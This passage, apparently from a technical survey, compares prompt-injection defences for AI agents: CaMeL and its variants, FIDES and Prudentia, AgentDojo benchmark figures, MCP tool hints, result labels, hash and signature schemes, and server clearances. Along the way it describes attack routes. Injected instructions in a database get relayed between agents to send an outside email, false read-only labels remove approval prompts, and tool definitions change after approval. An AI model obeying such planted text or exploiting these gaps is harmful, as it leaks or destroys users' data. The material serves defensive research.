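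Text that the privileged model writes into the program also counts as trusted. If the model invented the job number `abc123`, the number's label would list no untrusted source, and a policy that blocked only untrusted sources would allow the call. The label would also not list the cluster's listing as a source, so a stricter policy could block the call by requiring that source.

False content can still mislead the user. Costa and colleagues point out that an instruction in an email can make the quarantined model return an empty summary. The program then delivers that summary as planned. The labels also don't show whether a temperature on a web page is correct.

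CaMeL's guarantee protects very little in some tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on a task where the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so the file's author could choose any of them. An attack succeeded this way once with each of the two models tested when policies were off, but none succeeded when they were on.

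The interpreter's tracking also has gaps. It updates a variable's label only when an assignment runs. If the program skips an assignment because of a private bank balance, the unchanged variable reveals something about the balance but keeps its public label. An outsider cannot write such a program, because the privileged model never reads the outsider's text, but a program might contain the pattern by accident. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL's automatic retries can leak private data one bit at a time. Their own language closes both gaps, and they proved in Lean, a proof-checking language, that it protects secrets. The proof does not cover what someone could learn from whether a program finishes.

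### When one agent calls another

Peters-Gill and colleagues show that agents that are each safe under CaMeL can be unsafe together. In their experiment, an orchestrator agent received a request to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. It could call one agent that read a database and another that sent Slack messages and emails. All three agents used GPT-5.2 and ran CaMeL without policies.

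The researchers put a hostile instruction in the database. The orchestrator's privileged model never read it, but its program inserted the summary into the sentence it sent to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request, so its privileged model read the hostile text and added an email to an outside address.

The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, gives every call between agents two arguments. One contains the instruction, which must not depend on any tool output. The other contains the data, with its labels, and the receiving agent's privileged model cannot read it. In tests with five models and 949 attacks on each, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL running separately in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

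A client could have the same problem with an MCP server that runs an agent behind a tool. If the tool accepts only a single string, the client cannot mark which part is the user's instruction and which part came from a stranger.

### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a bank, Slack and a travel service. The security tests put injected instructions in the text that tools return, then check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

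Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, list the CaMeL paper's results for GPT-4o beside their own run of the same model without a defence:

| | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks completed | 83.0% | 53.6% |
| Tasks completed during an attack | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Successful attacks | 57.7% | 0.0% |

CaMeL prevented every attack, but its completion rate on harmless tasks was about 29 percentage points lower than the undefended agent's. It also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median task. During attacks, CaMeL completed slightly more tasks than the undefended agent, which the injections often diverted from its work.

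According to Garby and colleagues, the CaMeL paper counted two injections as successful elsewhere in its evaluation. In one, the user asked the agent to make a payment described in a document that the attacker had changed. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark wrongly scored the quotation as a successful attack.

Garby and colleagues also measured the effect of the policies. They ran the 16 banking tasks three times with each of two models:

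| Model | Policies | Harmless runs completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 (66.7%) | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 (70.8%) | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 357 |

Turning the policies on stopped the last few successful attacks and cut the completion rate almost in half. With only 16 different tasks, the margins of error are more than 20 percentage points, but the drop was similar for both models. Banking is also a hard case, because many of the tasks require the agent to act on the contents of a file.

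Two papers on rival systems report low completion rates for CaMeL across the whole benchmark. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. *MetaPermit* (2026) ran CaMeL with the model MiniMax-M2.7 and examined 5,581 cases in which the attack failed but the result was useless to the user. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls before it stopped with a message. An agent that stops this early blocks attacks by doing very little, so an attack success rate near zero means little without the completion rate.

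AgentDojo's attacks have also become so easy to resist that the benchmark can no longer distinguish a strong defence from a weak one. Bhagwatkar and colleagues had a language model remove suspicious instructions from each tool result before the agent read it. This simple filter also reduced successful attacks to 0%, and the agent completed 74.1% of the harmless tasks, far more than with CaMeL. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence.

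But the filter is a model that reads hostile text, and a determined attacker can adapt to it, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did with 12 other defences. Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks fails as a security measure because attackers will look for the other 1%. The better reason to use CaMeL is its structure, which keeps attackers from adding steps no matter how they word the text. In 97 of the 144 pairings of banking tasks and attacks, the attack needed a tool call or file that an ordinary program for the user's task would never include.

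### FIDES

FIDES, developed by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, uses similar labels but does not require a complete program in advance. The planning model chooses one tool call at a time, in the usual loop. An integrity label records whether data is trusted, and a confidentiality label records who may read it.

When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES puts it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have an isolated model extract something from it. If the planner inspects the contents itself, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and the policies then block consequential actions such as payments.

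FIDES can also limit how much information reaches the planner. Suppose the user wants the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The isolated model reads the emails and can return only "true" or "false", so the planner receives one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction. A policy can then let the planner continue, and the isolated model extracts the date and time, which go directly into the calendar call. An attacker could still use this to create a false calendar entry, but not to send an email or make a payment.

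The AgentDojo results with GPT-4o show what the hidden variables contribute. "Ordinary agent" here means one that reads every tool result directly:

| Tasks completed | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

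Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With policies, none succeeded against either. These counts exclude cases the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored, including attacks that changed an answer's text without causing a forbidden action.

The policies therefore provided the security, and hiding text in variables let the agent complete some of the tasks they had blocked. Hiding text didn't help in travel, where the policies rarely blocked the ordinary agent and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o.

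### When the next step depends on the text

If a user asks an agent to "do whatever is on my to-do list", CaMeL's privileged model has to write the program without seeing the list, so it cannot know which tools the tasks will need. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 tasks by whether the right calls depend on what the tools return. Their percentages work out to 20 tasks where they do. For the other 77, the model can plan the sequence of calls in advance, although 51 of those need a model to read or summarise text along the way.

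Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how planning in advance affects task completion on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. They turned all policies off, so strict rules could not explain the result. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two.

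Most failures happened because the agent needed a step that became apparent only after a tool answered. In others, a tool returned data for a slightly different machine or date range, and the program carried on as if the data were right. An ordinary agent can notice the mismatch because it reads the tool's answer.

CaMeL also needs the format of each tool's results in advance, because the program has to extract values from them. The researchers had to add this information to every tool description. An MCP server can supply it in an output schema, but many do not.

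FIDES partly answers the objection, because it can plan as it goes and reveal a limited answer when needed. This does not help with the to-do list if each entry can contain any request. A client cannot use rules about sources to tell a task the user wrote from one that someone else slipped into the same file, unless it knows who wrote each entry.

The approach has also spread to agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the planner writes a long program that anticipates the screens the agent may encounter. On 17 test tasks, this method used about 3.4 million tokens and cost $5.40. A variant of FIDES used far more tokens.

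### Approval prompts

A strict policy denies many harmless calls, and asking the user to approve each denied call could cause approval fatigue. Kolluri and colleagues reply that the usual comparison is unfair because researchers compare a labelled agent that has nobody to approve its denied calls with an undefended agent that may do anything. Many products already ask the user about every consequential action, and labels let the client skip that prompt when a call satisfies the policy.

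Counted this way, basic label tracking reduced approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. The researchers then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner takes the policies into account to avoid breaking them. Prudentia reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 and, when nobody was available to approve anything, completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES.

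Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text, which marks it as trusted. If an email contains a list of ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. But if the user overlooks a hostile instruction among the tasks, the endorsement gives it the same authority as the rest, and the agent will not ask again. Separate approvals would at least show the user each call before it runs.

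The researchers counted the approval requests in harmless test runs and assumed a person would have granted each one. They did not test real users, so the results show that people would see fewer requests, but not that people would answer them better.

### Who writes the policies

Someone has to write a policy for every tool and keep it up to date. The CaMeL paper itself names this as a limitation, and Willison, who is otherwise enthusiastic, is nervous about any design that expects ordinary users to think about security policies. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, warn that a company with hundreds of internal tools could end up with duplicated and contradictory rules. They propose grouping actions by risk:

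- Reading public or openly shared data needs only a basic check of its source.
- Changes within the user's own files need a confirmation if any argument is untrusted.
- Emails, payments and other actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders need the full policy check and a strong form of approval.

This would reduce the number of separate rules, but Tallam and Miller report no test of it with CaMeL.

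A policy that covers several steps is harder to write, because CaMeL's policies judge one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose agent may disconnect a computer from the network only after another team has approved it. CaMeL would discover a missing approval only when it reached the disconnection, perhaps after a long and expensive analysis. CaMeLoT checks the whole program before any tool runs, against rules such as this one:

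> Always (isolated(host) ⇒ approved(host))

The software converts the program into a diagram of possible states and searches every path for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it describes that path to the privileged model, which can add the missing approval step and try again. CaMeLoT can also have a language model translate rules from plain English. This saves the policy's author some work, but a person still has to check the translation because the guarantee depends on it.

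Someone also has to assign the labels. For an email, Costa and colleagues suggest treating the sender and recipients as the permitted readers, though they note that someone may have shared it more widely. A tool result from an MCP server normally has no such information, so the client needs labelling rules for each tool or has to trust labels from the server. A wrong label defeats the policy without causing an error. If the client labelled Bob's meeting notes as the user's own text, the planted address would count as the user's choice, and the email would go out without prompting the user.

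## Proposals to label and sign tools and their results

A server can often label a tool result better than the client's developer can. GitHub's server, for example, can look up whether an issue is in a public repository. MCP already lets servers label their tools, and several proposals would extend the labels to results or add signatures.

### The four hints

A tool definition can include four true-or-false annotations about the tool's behaviour, which MCP calls hints. They are all optional, and their defaults assume the worst. The last column gives examples from a post that Model Context Protocol published in March 2026:

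| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | What a client might do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the approval prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems, such as the internet | True | Treat the output as untrusted |

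A client should therefore assume that an unlabelled tool can delete data and exchange data with unknown parties. Many servers provide no hints, and clients vary in how strictly they follow the defaults.

Clients must treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but each client decides which servers to trust. According to the same post, most clients trust any server the user has installed. An unknown server that someone installs to try it out gets the same trust as the company's own server. Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, part of the Java SDK documentation, advises clients never to base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers.

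The damage a false hint can do depends on how the client uses it. Dumbris (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations*, reports that ChatGPT's developer mode displays "READ" or "WRITE" beside each tool, while Visual Studio Code skips the confirmation for read-only tools. If a tool that deletes data were labeled read-only, ChatGPT would show the user a misleading label, but Visual Studio Code would run the tool without asking for confirmation.

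### Approval in Codex

OpenAI's Codex uses the hints to decide when to ask for approval. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* describes its rules as of April 2026:

- A read-only tool may run without approval if the user has chosen a permissive policy.
- A destructive tool always needs approval, even if the server has also labelled it read-only.
- An open-world tool may get extra scrutiny, depending on the policy.

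A user can also set `destructive_enabled = false` for an app, which makes its destructive tools unavailable.

If a server labels a tool called `delete_notes` read-only and not destructive, Codex may run it without asking, and the `destructive_enabled` setting does not block it. The same thing happens if a developer sets the wrong label by mistake.

According to the article, the sandbox and an independent reviewing model would still protect the user. But the sandbox cannot help if the notes are on a remote server, because the deletion happens there. The reviewing model may not help either, because auto-review covers only MCP calls that require approval, and the false label may have removed that requirement.

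A tool call can leak data even when its read-only label is accurate. A web search changes nothing, but it sends the search terms to an outside company, and those terms could include a user's salary. A client that skips approval prompts for read-only tools should still ask the user before calling those that are also open-world. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* suggests allowing such calls only when all their arguments are public.

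### Asking the server about one call

A hint applies to the whole tool. If `manage_files` can both read and delete files, the accurate label is "destructive", and the client may ask for approval every time the agent reads a file. *SEP-1862*, by Sam Morrow of GitHub (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), proposes that before each call the client send the server the tool's name and the intended arguments. The server would reply with labels for that call, such as read-only if the action is `read`.

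This would reduce unnecessary prompts, but the server would receive the arguments before the user approved anything. A malicious server could collect private data from these requests even if the user refused every call. A client should check the arguments before it asks for the labels, or use this feature only with servers it trusts.

### Labels on results: SEP-1913

Morrow and Robert Reichel of OpenAI wrote SEP-1913, a draft Specification Enhancement Proposal for labelling the data that tools return. A server could rate a result's sensitivity as low, medium or high, mark the result as private or as coming from an open source, flag malicious activity, and record where the data came from. If a search returned both public and private items, each item could have its own labels.

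The client would combine these labels as the session continued. Dumbris summarises the rules, which amount to the following:

- The session's sensitivity is the highest level so far and never falls.
- Once a yes-or-no label, such as "private", has been true, it stays true.
- The list of sources only grows.

Suppose a stranger asks in a public GitHub issue when the next version will come out, and the user tells the agent to reply. The agent reads the issue, a confidential plan in a private repository and the company's own style guide:

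| The agent reads | Labels on the result | Labels on the session afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The issue | Low, open source | Low, open source; from the issue |
| The plan | High, private | High, private, open source; from the issue and the plan |
| The style guide | Low | High, private, open source; from all three |

The agent then proposes to post a comment, using a tool labeled open-world. In *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, gyorgy gives the example of a policy against sending private data to open-world tools. A client that applied this policy would block the comment or ask the user, even though the agent read the harmless style guide last.

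These labels apply to the session as a whole, so they are coarser than CaMeL's, which apply to each value. The client would also stop a comment that said only "Thanks, we'll look into it", because the session contains private data.

### A working version from GitHub and Microsoft

Microsoft and GitHub have already added a simpler form of result labels to GitHub's MCP server, which can mark content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private repositories as private and trusted. An experimental setting in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, combines these labels during a session.

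A policy prevents the agent from posting in public once a session contains both untrusted text and private data. The policy would have blocked the pull request in Invariant Labs' demonstration. The agent can still copy a fix between two private repositories, which a limit of one repository per session would not allow.

Treating everything in a private repository as trusted is a simplification. An employee may have pasted a customer's email into a private issue, and the email could contain an injection.

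Labels can also prevent leaks when there is no attacker. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer his unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains unpublished sales figures, and another is from Marco, who may not see them yet. As in FIDES, only people who may read both emails may read a reply based on them. Here that is only Alex, so the agent cannot send the reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, he would be allowed to read the reply, and the agent could send it without asking Alex.

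The labels go in `_meta`, MCP's field for additional information, so clients that do not support labels can ignore them. Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels for servers that do not provide them, but someone has to write a labelling function for each tool.

### Where SEP-1913 stands

The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists SEP-1913 as a draft. Under the protocol's procedure, this means that a sponsor has agreed to take the proposal on, but it has not been accepted and is not part of MCP. The interest group behind the charter, which Morrow and Reichel lead, can only make recommendations. One of its open questions is whether results should have annotations at all.

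The Model Context Protocol roadmap of 16 November 2026 does not list trust labels as planned work. Older proposals now need a place in the review queue and the support of a working group or the core maintainers. The review period for the March 2027 version ends in mid-January, two and a half months before the release, so SEP-1913 is unlikely to be in that version.

In the meantime, developers can experiment with a trial Python implementation in kapil8811's pull request, *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*. It includes a clinic's server with eight labelled tools.

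The roadmap also shows that standardising labels does not guarantee their use. Most implementers have not adopted MCP's existing annotations for the intended audience and priority of a piece of content, and the maintainers are considering whether to deprecate them.

### The dispute over labels

The main objection to these proposals was first raised before any of them, when MCP's developers were discussing the original hints. Co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use information it cannot trust. Basil Hosmer, who had written the proposal for those hints, argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the tool's display title.

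gyorgy makes the same argument against the newer proposals. A server that lies in a tool's description can also lie in a label on a result, and the client has no way to tell. gyorgy still wants both proposals adopted, because they would help honest servers, but expects security to come from sandboxes, network controls and independent scanners.

Supporters mostly accept this. The Model Context Protocol's post says that annotations don't enforce anything and that a guarantee against exfiltration requires network controls or a sandbox. It defends labels as one input to a client's policy. For example, a company could trust the labels from its own servers and use them to block open-world tools after an agent has read private data. For *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, Ntousakis (2026) built a gateway that intercepts every MCP tool call and enforces policies based on annotations.

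Separating the two kinds of attack resolves much of the disagreement. In the GitHub demonstration, the server was honest and a stranger had written the hostile text, so an accurate label from GitHub would have given the client the information it needed. In a tool-poisoning attack, the server's operator is the attacker and will choose whatever label helps the attack.

The harm a false label can do also depends on how the client uses it. A false "read-only" label can remove an approval prompt, so a client should accept that label only from a trusted server. A false "destructive" label usually just adds an unnecessary prompt. A false "private" label can cause more trouble, because a hostile server could mark all its results as private and make the client block the user's legitimate work for the rest of the session.

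### Definitions that change after approval

Labels and descriptions can both change after the user has approved a tool. MCP has a notice for changes to a server's tool list:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "notifications/tools/list_changed"
}
```

The notice prompts the client to fetch the list again, but it does not identify the tool or the change. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) rules for the notice do not require the client to ask the user before using the new definitions. Many changes are harmless, such as a corrected spelling, and MCP generally leaves consent to the application.

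A malicious server could change a tool without sending a notice, so even a rule requiring consent after every notice would not stop it. The specification recommends but does not require sending notices, and only subscribed clients receive them.

The stored hashes that Shaikh and Montaruli recommend reveal a changed definition even without a notice. In Python, a client could calculate one like this:

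```python
import hashlib, json

def fingerprint(tool):
    text = json.dumps(tool, sort_keys=True)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()
```

The function puts the field names in a fixed order, so the hash stays the same if a server only rearranges them. The client stores the hash with the server's address and the tool's name, and replaces the hash only after the user approves the new version.

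The client should also keep the old definition, since a hash shows that something changed but not what. It can then show the user the difference:

```text
search_notes, on notes.example.com, has changed since you approved it.
New argument:   account_email (text)
Read-only:      no, now yes
Description:    unchanged
```

In this example, the tool now requests an email address, and its new label could remove later approval prompts. Both changes deserve the user's attention. Asking about every new icon would only add to approval fatigue, so a client could accept changes without asking if they affect neither the model's input nor the client's checks.

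Any permission the user has given should also depend on the hash. Codex's "Allow and remember" option stores an approval for one session under the server, a connector identifier and the tool's name. As described, that record does not include the tool's definition, so the approval would still apply if the definition changed during the session.

A server could avoid this check by leaving the definition unchanged and asking for the email address in an error message, so the client still has to check error text and arguments.

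### Signed definitions

A hash shows that a definition has changed but not who wrote it. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that tool providers sign their definitions. A provider signs each definition with its private key and gives clients the matching public key, which they use to check the signature against the text.

Under ETDI, short for Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, every change to a definition requires a new version number and a new signature. The client handles a definition as follows:

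1. It checks the signature and rejects the tool if the check fails.
2. If it has not seen the tool before, it asks the user for approval.
3. If the version number is the same as before, it compares the hashes and asks again if they differ.
4. If the version is newer, it asks the user to approve it.
5. It stores the approved version and its hash.

The sample code lets the client's developer choose whether to allow, warn about or block an older version. As written, it only logs a warning, then accepts the older version and stores it as approved. An attacker could bring back an old definition with a known flaw, since its signature would still be valid. A client should block older versions or ask the user.

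A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this exact text, not that the text is true or the tool is harmless. For example, a publisher could sign a read-only label for a tool that deletes files. The signature proves that the publisher signed the text only if the client got the public key from a reliable source and nobody has stolen the private key.

Signatures make it harder to impersonate a known company. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker's tool copies the name, description and claimed publisher of a document scanner. Without signatures, a client might not be able to tell the two tools apart. If a signed label is false, the signature also helps establish who was responsible.

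ETDI does not fully address another of the paper's examples. A user approves a tool that changes the desktop wallpaper, and the provider later alters the tool's code to upload financial documents as well. The definition and version number stay the same, so the signature and hash still match. Bhatt and colleagues suggest including a hash of the tool's API contract, a formal description of the requests and responses it supports. This would reveal a change to the contract, but a dishonest provider can change the code without changing the contract.

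The paper also describes a version in which an identity provider, a service that vouches for accounts, issues a token for each tool version and can revoke it. The drawbacks include key management, slower calls and more approval prompts. The paper links to a prototype but reports no measurements of its security or speed.

### Signed clearances for servers

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes signing a statement about the server instead of its tools. The server publishes a short document, called a clearance, that gives its identity and the most sensitive level of data it may handle. Before using any tool, the client checks that the document is signed with a key it trusts and that the clearance is high enough for the task. For example, a server cleared for "internal" data could not receive "confidential" data.

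Each key also has a highest clearance it can sign, so a key that may approve servers only for internal data cannot sign anything higher. The document can list the web addresses where it is valid. Metere added a check of this list after tests showed that an earlier version did not tie a clearance to the server's address.

The client also keeps an allowlist of tools for each server. It blocks calls to any unlisted tool before contacting the server, however the server labels that tool. For example, Metere's company, Enclawed, wanted its agent to use Google's Gmail server to search messages and write drafts but not to delete anything.

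In tests, a language model generated 27,025 different tool names meant to get past the allowlist and forged 14,378 clearances. The client refused all of them. This is good evidence that the code works as designed, but an exact comparison should reject any name not on the list, and the model had no key to sign a clearance.

Clearances do not cover tool definitions that change after approval. The signed document contains no tool definitions, and the allowlist contains only names, so an approved tool could keep its name and get a malicious description. Metere leaves such changes to a separate monitor that compares each definition with the first version it recorded, so the client would still need to store hashes or do something equivalent. Clearances also do not check the content that an approved server returns.

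Adoption is another obstacle. Google does not publish a clearance for its Gmail server, so Enclawed relies on a file it signed itself and on the allowlist. Metere argues that servers will publish clearances only once MCP's maintainers agree on a standard format. Hashes and allowlists do not need such an agreement, because a client can create both without the server's cooperation.
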